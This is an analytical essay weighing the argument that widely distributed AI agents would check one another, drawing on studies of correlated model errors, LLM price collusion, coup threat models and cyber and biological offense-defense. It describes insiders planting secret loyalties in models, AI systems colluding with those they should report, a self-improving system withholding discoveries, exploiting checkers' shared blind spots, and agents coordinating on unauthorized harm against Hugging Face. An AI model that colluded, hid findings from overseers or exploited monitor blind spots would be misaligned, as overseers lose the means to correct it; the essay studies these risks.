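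Suppose, for illustration, that each user gives an agent 20 tasks a day, and that the agent seriously betrays its user once in every 100,000 tasks, at random. A user would wait almost 14 years, on average, to be betrayed, but a billion users would experience about 200,000 betrayals a day. Their combined experience would therefore expose a fault of this kind almost immediately, even though one person's good experience is only weak evidence that the fault is absent.

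That considerably strengthens Zuckerberg's case. But it depends on people recognising betrayals and someone collecting the reports, which could be harder in the fully private mode he promises, where even Meta can't see what an agent does.

A betrayal can be hard to recognise. Legal advice is what economists call a credence good, meaning that the buyer can't easily judge its quality even after receiving it. A client who loses may not know whether the lawyer was bad or the case was weak. A Lawfare discussion of Curl and colleagues' report gives this difficulty as one reason lawyers are expensive. Much of a superintelligence's advice would also be hard to judge, because people would ask for it when they didn't know the answer themselves.

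Small disloyalties would be even harder to notice. Zuckerberg's agent plans recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients. If such an agent favoured a brand of flour because its maker had paid, the user would not taste the difference. Zuckerberg doesn't propose this, but he never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land.

An agent can also be loyal to its user and bad for everyone else. In Tech Policy Press, Roy Austin, a former Meta employee, complains about how willing the company's models are to please users who want to say that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Those users have no reason to report a fault. Similarly, if a popular agent had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a user who gave it up would lose all of its benefits but barely reduce the risk. Hanson's argument works for mistakes that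 hurt the customer, but in these cases most of the harm falls on other people.

The most serious case is an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to do something drastic and succeed. Under a common statistical rule, n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A billion people using an agent 20 times a day would carry out about seven trillion trials a year, so a year without failures would give an extremely low limit. But the limit applies only to situations like the ones people have tried, so seven trillion everyday errands would provide almost no evidence about what the agent would do if it could take control of a data centre.

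Mass adoption would therefore be good evidence that agents are useful and that their everyday faults are rare. It can't prove that agents are aligned in the cases that worry Zuckerberg's critics, because users would encounter those cases too late or not at all.

### Seizing power without soldiers

The premise that concentrated power is dangerous is more convincing than the claim about mass adoption. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, explained in a 2025 report how a small group could use AI to take over a country. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed the help of many other people, including soldiers willing to shoot and officials willing to carry out the new government's orders. These people could refuse or warn others, and fear of this must have deterred many plots. AI systems that could replace them would remove this protection.

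A head of state might order the army, perhaps quite openly, to use AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. An insider at an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty. The models would serve customers and government departments normally until the insider wanted to use them, and if they helped build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. A small group might also have sole access to a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

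Wider access directly counters that kind of monopoly. The Forethought researchers recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, so that none can surprise the others. Their proposal is much narrower than giving everyone access, but it is consistent with Zuckerberg's view that a laboratory with a secret superintelligence would be dangerous even if its staff meant well.

Broad access to AI gives less protection against the other routes. If a billion people used agents secretly loyal to the same plotter, broad access would give the plotter a billion helpers. A soldier's refusal to fire matters because he holds the gun, but a citizen's superintelligent assistant can't refuse on behalf of a robot army. To replace the protection that soldiers and officials used to provide, independent people would need some control over the weapons and computers.

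A coup of this kind would also make a loss of control over AI more likely. The plotters would have to trust AI systems with armed force while removing the people who might have supervised them. If the systems were less loyal than the plotters believed, they would already have much of what they needed to take over themselves.

### One AI or many

The technologist Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion about distribution for different reasons. He contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" one, in which almost everybody has access to many models. He expects accidents and malicious uses in the plural world, as happened with the printing press and the internet. But he argues that the fear of runaway AI comes mostly from thought experiments, whereas more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power.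 He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a singleton.

That is a reasonable demand to make of someone who wants a singleton, but not of someone who only wants slower development or stricter testing. The evidence for the fear of losing control has also become less hypothetical since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A reader commenting on Naam's post raises another objection, asking him to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons", which the plural societies he admires did not distribute.

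Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compared the two futures in January 2026, calling them "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". He is more doubtful than Naam about which is better. The main advantage he sees in having many AIs is that people can learn from their mistakes. If a single AI will control everything, its makers have to align it correctly the first time. He thinks alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked fairly well. This advantage lasts only if people survive the first bad AI and still have enough power to build a better one.

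Millidge also explains why a singleton might not appear. To escape its competitors, an AI would have to double its abilities in much less time than they needed to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, as he estimates, a leader seven months ahead could complete only one or two rounds before its competitors caught up. An AI that could acquire new skills without retraining might improve much faster, so he only tentatively expects that no singleton will appear.

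Even a leader that kept growing could face a coalition. If its strength were 30 and three rivals had 20 each, it would defeat any one of them, but together they could defeat it. Millidge has seen this in multiplayer strategy games, where weaker players unite against the strongest and the game usually settles into a continuing war between two evenly matched alliances. This might prevent a singleton but still be unpleasant to live under. He suggests that AIs might escape the stalemate by dividing resources according to their power, but people with no power of their own would get very little from such a bargain.

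He also argues that having many AIs is risky because those that spend some of their effort helping people may lose out to those that spend all of it on growth. The population could then become less aligned even if most of the AIs started out aligned. A singleton has no such competitors. Safeguards that stop a bad AI from taking over would also stop a good one from eliminating its bad rivals.

### Defence before distribution

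Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours decentralisation but doesn't trust it to produce safety on its own. In *d/acc* (Vitalik, 2025), he defends "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". By this he means speeding up technologies that are more useful for protection than attack and don't require people to trust a central authority. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

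His reason is that free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easier, spreading technology may prevent any one group from ruling the world, but it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe. That risk also gives somebody an opening to offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. He adds that decentralisation alone does not adequately address the danger that AI systems will disempower people in general. These are serious objections to Zuckerberg's argument from someone who also dislikes central control.

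The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that defences take decades to build, but superintelligence might be only a few years away. He therefore proposed legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. If that was not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all approved them every week, and at least one body would have no military connection. The bodies couldn't exempt a favoured user, because their approval would cover every chip or none.

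Any one of the three could stop the whole system by refusing, which concentrates considerable power in them, though only the power to stop it. Buterin considers it temporary, since a laptop might do in five years what requires a supercomputer now. He also wants people to build AI as tools under close human direction for now, while Zuckerberg promises everyone an agent that works around the clock.

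### Rivalry and law

The physicist and novelist David Brin expects AI systems to check one another directly, whether or not they serve different people. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023), he argues that only AI will be quick enough to catch AI cheating, and that people should give AI systems a reason to inform on each other. He argues that competition between elites in courts, markets, science and democracy restrained powerful people in the past. Brin (2024) compares this to how people already use lawyers against one another.

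For competing AI systems to check one another, each must be identifiable and accountable. Brin proposes that every highly capable system have a registered identity, anchored in a particular piece of hardware that he calls its "soul kernel". Customers and other AIs could check the registration and refuse to deal with any system that lacked one. Weaker systems would need a registered one to vouch for them. An AI that exposed a rival's bad behaviour might earn extra memory or processing power.

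The threat of a boycott can work well against an AI that needs customers, but it would not stop one that intended to break into a laboratory. The scheme would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, since people could run unregistered copies. And people would have to decide whether an accusation was true, even when they couldn't follow the evidence. Brin leaves the courtroom procedure to others and writes of his proposal, "I don't know that it will work."

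Hanson relies more on law. In an October 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compared living among superior robots to choosing a country in which to retire. A sensible retiree would care more about whether the inhabitants respected other people's property than about their values. He argued that people could live comfortably on their investments if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also on Overcoming Bias, he adds that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who have little in common.

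A commenter on the 2009 post points out that engineers would have to build respect for the law into robots, and asks why they should stop there. The powerful can also need law among themselves without extending it to everyone. Slave-owning societies, for example, enforced contracts between owners while denying slaves any protection. Hanson could reply that robots that robbed humans would make one another nervous about who was next, but robots would have an obvious way to separate themselves from humans, so robbing humans might not make them fear one another.

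Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from a similar idea but propose giving AI systems legal rights. Their game-theoretic models suggest that under current law, humans and advanced AIs with conflicting goals would face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best strategy is to disempower or destroy the other. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, they would have something to lose by fighting. They would also have lawful interests separate from any user's, which is very different from what Zuckerberg promises.

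| | What would stop a dangerous AI | Whose goals the AI systems would pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Agents belonging to other people and businesses | Mostly their users' |
| Naam | A resilient society in which almost everyone has AI | Those of many different users |
| Millidge | Coalitions of other AIs | Possibly their own |
| Buterin | Better defences, with an emergency brake | Their users', with people closely involved |
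| Brin | Registered rivals that gain by exposing it | Their own, under rules people influence |
| Hanson | A law that AIs also need among themselves | Their makers' and customers', and later perhaps their own |

### Conditions for a balance of power

These proposals have different mechanisms, but each would fail if any of five conditions were badly violated.

1. Comparable strength. The other systems, at least together, must be able to overcome the strongest one, and they must act before it is too late. Their strength depends on computing power and access to physical equipment as well as on the quality of the model. Zuckerberg also wants the police and the army to have more resources than the criminals they face, so he needs a government strong enough to stop any criminal but not strong enough to become a tyranny.

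2. Independent failures. If five systems each have a 10% chance of failing to stop an attack, and their failures are unrelated, all five will fail once in 100,000 attacks. If there is also a 1% chance that they share a fault that disables them all, the figure rises to about one in 100. Adding more copies of the same model barely helps.

3. Loyalty to different people. Agents with separate owners provide little protection if they secretly obey one company, or if they would rather cooperate with each other than serve the people they work for. Brin's version can manage without loyalty to users, but it still needs AIs that prefer exposing a rival to making a deal with it.

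4. Enforceable rules. Competition is useful when cheating costs more than it gains. Somebody must be able to identify the system responsible and then take away its computing power, money or access. A court that can't do this to a superintelligence is only giving it advice.

5. People strong enough to count. Agents may balance one another perfectly well and still ignore the people they were built to serve. People need to retain something that the systems depend on or can't override, such as control of the computers or a legal power that other institutions will enforce. Their labour has given them much of their bargaining power in the past, and agents that can do all of it would take that away, however widely companies distributed them.

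## Whether AI systems do check one another

Nobody has run the most important test of a balance of power, in which one very capable AI system tries to take over and others try to stop it. But researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes and observed how agents with competing interests deal with one another. Whether rival systems would stay close in strength is harder to test, and for now researchers mostly rely on calculations.

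### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random guesses among them would have matched a third of the time. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

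Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes coincided, even if different companies had built them. This is a problem for the balance-of-power argument, because only very capable systems could check a superintelligence. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake, so it tended to overrate weaker models.

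Studies from 2026 have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been unrelated, all nine would almost never have been wrong on the same pair, but this happened on 51 pairs. Claude and Gemini, which come from rival companies, had the most similar errors of any two models.

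A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli measured r at 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applied the same formula to forecasting. Ten copies of one model were worth 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents built on different models were worth 2.2.

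Ambiguous sentences might explain Kohli's result. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen, so the models may simply have read some sentences differently from people. However, on the pairs where at least 80% of the readers agreed, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7.

### What a shared flaw does

Suppose ten AI systems inspect the work of another, and each misses 30% of the faults in it. If their misses are unrelated, about six faults in a million will get past all ten (0.3 to the power of 10). But if 5% of faults are of a kind that none of the ten can detect, perhaps because they were all trained on similar data, at least 5% will get past them, and this would be true even of a thousand checkers with the same flaw.

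Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a formula for this. If a shared flaw blinds every checker in a fraction π of cases, and each checker otherwise misses a fault with probability a, the chance that all m checkers miss it is

π + (1 − π) × a^m

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of checkers grows, but the first stays the same. If π is 5% and each checker misses 30% of faults overall, a is about 26%.

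| Number of checkers | Chance that all miss a fault, if their misses are unrelated | The same, if a shared flaw blinds them all in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

Adding checkers beyond the fifth barely lowers the risk. Halving the risk from the shared flaw would bring the total down to about 2.5%, which no number of extra checkers could do.

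The 5% is invented, but it is close to some measured figures. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of the sentence pairs. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. With so few problems that every model failed, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of those problems may have been too hard for any model of the time, but a fault too hard for every checker to find is as dangerous as one they all miss for another reason.

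The rate also depends heavily on the task. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 tested models got wrong. But when models had to answer such questions without a list of options, all of them failed on 10 out of 79. Checking another system's work is more like the open version, since the checker has no list of possible faults to choose from.

A shared flaw can also come from what the systems read. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI agents traded one asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With good information, the agents moved the price towards the asset's true value, and the market worked better the more of them there were. Every agent then received the same commentary claiming that the official estimate of the value was 25–30% too high. The agents believed it and traded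 on it, and in a market full of them the price strayed further from the true value than in one with only random traders. Each simulated market used a single family of models, so the experiment doesn't show how much a mixture would have helped. In a separate test of seven models, however, the more capable ones behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

These averages probably understate the danger from a system that is trying to avoid detection. In the table, the shared flaw matters in 5% of cases because faults occur at random. A system that knew which faults its checkers couldn't see would choose those every time.

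### When partial independence helps

A supporter of the balance-of-power argument can correctly reply that checkers don't have to be fully independent to be useful. In the table, even with the shared flaw, a second checker lowers the risk from 30% to 11.6%, and a third lowers it to 6.7%. The first few checkers reduce the risk most, so a handful of different systems provides much of the protection that a billion would.

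Choosing models from different makers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

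Their formula explains why. If two checkers miss faults with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 30% of faults, lowering the correlation between their misses (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both miss a fault from 16.6% to 14.5%. If r stays at 0.36 but each checker misses only 20% of faults, that chance falls to 9.8%. A more accurate checker is therefore usually a better choice than one whose misses are less correlated with the other checker's, unless the two candidates are about equally accurate.

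Using different models does help when they are about equally accurate. Chen found that a mixed group of such models beat repeated answers from the single best model by about 2.7 percentage points on average, but adding weaker models usually made a majority vote worse. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected groups of five models by how differently they composed their answers to unrelated questions. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. That improvement is useful, but much smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

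It also matters how the checkers reach a decision. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if a shared influence makes voters less reliable but never worse than a coin toss, a large enough majority will still be right. A majority doesn't help when the influence pushes most voters towards the same wrong answer, so in that case it is better to let any single checker raise the alarm. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, while the majority was right on 84.3%.

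The drawback of using many checkers is false alarms. If ten checkers each objected independently to 5% of harmless actions, at least one would object to about 40% of them. Somebody would then have to work out which objections were justified. This is practical when a fault is easy to confirm once pointed out, as with many software bugs, but it is much harder to judge whether a long-term plan hides a bad intention.

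People may be the most valuable addition to a group of AI checkers, because they make different mistakes from the AIs. Kohli estimates that a panel of human readers is worth four to six independent votes on the same material, about twice as many as the AI panel. This advantage will last only as long as people can follow what they are checking.

### Whether agents with different owners compete

AI systems that could detect one another's misconduct might still tolerate it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. Systems with the same goal can fail to coordinate, systems with different goals can fight, and systems that ought to compete can collude. Systems meant to check one another could fail in any of these ways. Each could assume that another had raised the alarm, they could attack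 one another, or they could collude with the system they were supposed to report.

Collusion has the best experimental evidence. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit but did not tell it to cooperate, and the agents could communicate only through the prices they set. Prices still settled above the competitive level, and under one version of the instructions the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

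In their written reasoning, the agents often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected their behaviour, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also hold for GPT-5.2, according to an August 2026 version of the paper.

A high price doesn't prove collusion, however, since an agent might just be bad at setting prices. In a real cartel, a firm that undercuts the others expects them to punish it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested for this punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing the rival's behaviour in the two versions. Of nine pricing agents without special training, only the one using GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It reached cartel-like prices in just two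 of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Most of the others followed fixed rules and responded little to their rivals, so a determined competitor could have undercut them.

Collusion also seems to become harder as the number of agents grows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports the following results for agents that value future profits highly:

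| Number of agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Mixing language models with a simpler learning algorithm prevented lasting collusion, because the simpler algorithm couldn't interpret the language models' attempts to keep prices high. These results support Zuckerberg's call for several laboratories with different models. They are less encouraging if only two or three companies have frontier systems, or if competing companies all use the same system.

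The pricing experiments also show that an agent's loyalty to its owner is not enough to protect other people. The agents served their firms well, and customers paid higher prices as a result. Similarly, two superintelligent agents could each be faithful to a different user and still find that the best deal for both users would harm everyone else.

Tran and Yu's training experiments point to a different problem, the expense of punishing a cheat. They trained small language models against a rival that kept undercutting them. A costly price war would have deterred the rival and paid off in the long run, but the models rarely tried one and never learned to wage one on their own. They learned to match the rival's price instead, which was cheaper. When the researchers forced some price wars during training, the models learned to wage them, but mostly in situations similar to the forced ones. Larger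 models might learn more. But if it is hard for AI systems to learn punishments that reduce their own short-term rewards, then systems that people expect to police one another may need direct rewards for doing so, as Brin proposes.

Agents can also cooperate outside markets in ways that nobody wants. According to Tieman and Markou, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had authorized in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and few refused. However, these agents all worked for one company, so they were not rivals in Zuckerberg's sense.

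### Whether one system could outgrow the rest

Even independent and honest rivals can't restrain a system much stronger than all of them together, and recursive self-improvement could produce such a system. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg concedes that the system in his example, with its hundredfold gain in efficiency, might become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

A smaller gain could be enough. Suppose the strength of a group of AI systems is its share of the world's computing power multiplied by how efficiently it uses that power. A system with share s then matches all the others combined when it is (1 − s)/s times as efficient as they are.

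| Share of the world's computing power | Efficiency advantage needed to match everyone else combined |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times |
| 5% | 19 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 25% | 3 times |

This is a crude measure, since a hundred mediocre chess players can't beat a grandmaster by pooling their brainpower. If quality matters more than quantity, a system might need less of an advantage than the table suggests. But it would also need access to money, factories or weapons, and its rivals might control those.

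Copying would limit the leader's advantage. Suppose a leader has 10% of the world's computing power and doubles its efficiency at a steady rate, while everyone else copies each improvement two months later. To match the rest combined, the leader would have to be nine times as efficient as they are. That takes just over three doublings within the two months, or one about every 19 days. If copying took seven months, doubling every 2.2 months would be enough. Secrecy could therefore matter as much as speed. A system that a laboratory uses only for its own research is harder to copy than a product on sale, which competitors can study.

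Zuckerberg's remedy, reserving most computing power for people's goals, works only if the machines serving people also become more efficient. Suppose every company joined the plan, with 90% of computing power serving people and 10% devoted to self-improvement. If the self-improving systems became 100 times as efficient and the other machines did not, people would direct only about 8% of the total intelligence. For people to direct most of it, the companies would have to limit self-improvement to less than 1% of their computing power. By Zuckerberg's account, a laboratory that did so little self-improvement would fall behind.

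Zuckerberg could answer that a company would quickly install the improvement on all its machines because it would cut costs enormously, and people would then direct 90% of the intelligence again. This is probably right for an ordinary invention. But here the company would be relying on the self-improving system to reveal what it had found, and Zuckerberg writes that such a system is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". If it had the goal of becoming more powerful than its rivals, it would have a reason to withhold its best discoveries.

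The plan also doesn't address companies that stay out of it. A laboratory with 5% of the world's computing power could devote all of it to self-improvement, though it would need a 19-fold advantage to match everyone else. Zuckerberg wants laboratories to watch their self-improving systems closely and to "coordinate and adjust" if they see signs of harmful behaviour. Since any laboratory that cut back alone would fall behind, competitors would have to agree on when to stop and have a way to check that each was complying.

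He also suggests that several laboratories might build self-improving systems at about the same time, and that these systems could check one another. This would be safer than having one system far ahead of the rest. But there would probably be only a few such systems, and if the pattern in today's models continued, they would make many of the same mistakes as one another.

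## When wide access helps defenders and when it helps attackers

Even if AI systems police one another poorly, giving everyone the same capability could make people safer by helping them protect themselves. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg imagines one person with the world's only cybersecurity superintelligence, who could break into almost any computer system. If everybody had one, he argues, people would use it to find and fix the weaknesses in every system, making them all more secure than they are today.

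Whether that happens depends mainly on four things:

1. How much an attack costs compared with stopping it.
2. How long people take to repair a weakness once somebody has found it.
3. Whether attackers must succeed many times to do great harm, or only once.
4. Whether defenders have more resources than attackers, and use them.

Zuckerberg relies mostly on his expectation that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this helps only if organisations invest in defence. Many run their own software that no large technology company protects, and an attacker who spends a little has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing. Free AI agents would make defence cheaper, so these organisations might gain the most from wide access.

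Whether a technology helps attackers or defenders also depends on politics and strategy. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies don't inherently favour attack or defence, and that even defensive ones such as anti-missile systems can be destabilising. It makes a partial exception for AI and especially for biotechnology.

### More capability on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They found that in several kinds of conflict, growth on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. In their simplest model of hacking, a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it, so the attacker can expect

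A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. Suppose there are 10 flaws and both sides find equally many. The attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all 10. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, but eventually the defender has found so many that few are left.

This is good theoretical support for Zuckerberg, but the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders repair everything they find. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. To allow for slow repairs, one can replace D in the formula with the number of flaws the defender actually repairs in time. An attacker can then expect the following number of usable flaws out of 10:

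| Flaws each side finds | Defender repairs all it finds | Defender repairs half | Defender repairs a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

If defenders repair half or less of what they find, the turning point never comes, and better tools for everyone keep helping the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools might lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. Shared blind spots make AI systems poor at checking one another, but in this case they would help defenders, because attackers would also miss any flaw that every tool misses.

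AI systems also need defending, and *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models how repeated testing can help. If a system has N weaknesses, each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any given one, and repairs are permanent, then the chance that any weakness remains after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 weaknesses and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none is left. With a 10% chance, about 100 rounds are enough. But if new kinds of attack keep becoming possible, for instance because a model can read longer documents, defenders may eventually stop every particular attack yet never reach a point where no attack would work.

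### When one success is enough

Counting successful attacks makes sense for fraud or burglary, where ten successes do roughly ten times the harm of one, but it is a poor measure of harm when a single success could kill millions of people.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably stop every individual or small group, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of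 global output for over a decade.

He illustrates this by imagining that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The number of people with access matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each year one in a million people with the means to carry out a catastrophic attack would attempt one, and that defenders stop 99% of attempts. If 10 million people have the means, there will be about 10 attempts a year, and one will succeed every 10 years on average. If only 1,000 people have the means, one will succeed every 100,000 years on average. Stopping 99% of attempts would be excellent against credit card fraud, but against catastrophic attacks it is adequate only if few people can attempt them.

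People who value privacy have a particular reason to worry about this. Bostrom thinks protecting civilisation against any invention of this kind would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. Zuckerberg's promise of a fully private mode would be hard to keep if millions of people had agents that could help with such an attack.

### Software in 2026

Cybersecurity should be one of the best cases for wide access, because most attacks do limited harm and a programmer can send a fix to millions of computers at once. There is now some evidence about how wide access is working. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The first three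 rows below come from KIberblick, which used a slightly lower count of disclosures to compare years. The last comes from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), which counted entries in the American cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 48,150 | 97,664 (to 14 November) |
| Share that attackers have used | About 1.4% | About 1.4% |
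| Median time from disclosure to first use by attackers | 120 days | 80 days (first half of the year) |
| Flaws added to the American agency's list | 224 | 324 (to 27 November) |

The share of flaws that attackers use has stayed at 1.4%, but the number of flaws has doubled, so attackers use about twice as many as before. Google's figures also show that the number of exploitations grew by almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Defenders therefore have more flaws to repair and about a third less time to repair them.

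Attackers have begun to use AI too. In May, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. The criminals' mistakes probably spoiled their plan, and the maker has since released a fix (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google expects attackers of every skill level to become able to develop such attacks. For now, AI may be helping defenders more. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI helps people who study flaws more than people who exploit them.

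The hard part is fixing the flaws. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found. In November, failures at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies suggested that rushed repairs were breaking things. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now take reports of less serious flaws in public so that more people can help.

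It isn't clear how long this will last. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in early November that the surge of AI-prompted repairs had peaked. Days later, Anthropic's deputy head of security predicted that a "vulnerability tsunami" would soon leave too little time to repair critical infrastructure. Both could be right, because Linux has many skilled maintainers, while a small water company may have none.

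Zuckerberg's claim is about the long run, so a bad year doesn't refute it. He expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", and points out that Hugging Face used open models to repair weaknesses after it was hacked. AI might also learn to check and install repairs as quickly as it finds flaws. Some people with no stake in Meta also support wide access. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open-source AI is important for protecting voting and benefits systems from AI-assisted hacking. But he doesn't want everyone to depend on Meta's models.

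The evidence so far suggests that wide access to these tools will probably help defenders eventually, but that the period before then could be dangerous. How long that period lasts depends more on how fast people repair flaws than on how fast AI finds them.

### Why biology is different

Protecting people against a new pathogen takes time because a countermeasure has to be tested, manufactured and delivered, and enough people must be willing to take it. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. This was extremely fast by pandemic standards, but most of the world's population still had to wait until 2021 or later.

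Better AI for defenders may not make up for this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence, but the slow spread of countermeasures is a good reason to take the possibility seriously.

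The need for physical production also hinders attackers. A hacker can carry out an entire attack on a computer, but a biological attack requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, which AI advice can make easier but not replace. Zuckerberg would therefore place controls on these physical steps. He expects materials to be easier to regulate than knowledge, and wants faster approval of new treatments. He also says that AI laboratories should continue reducing biological and chemical risks in their models.

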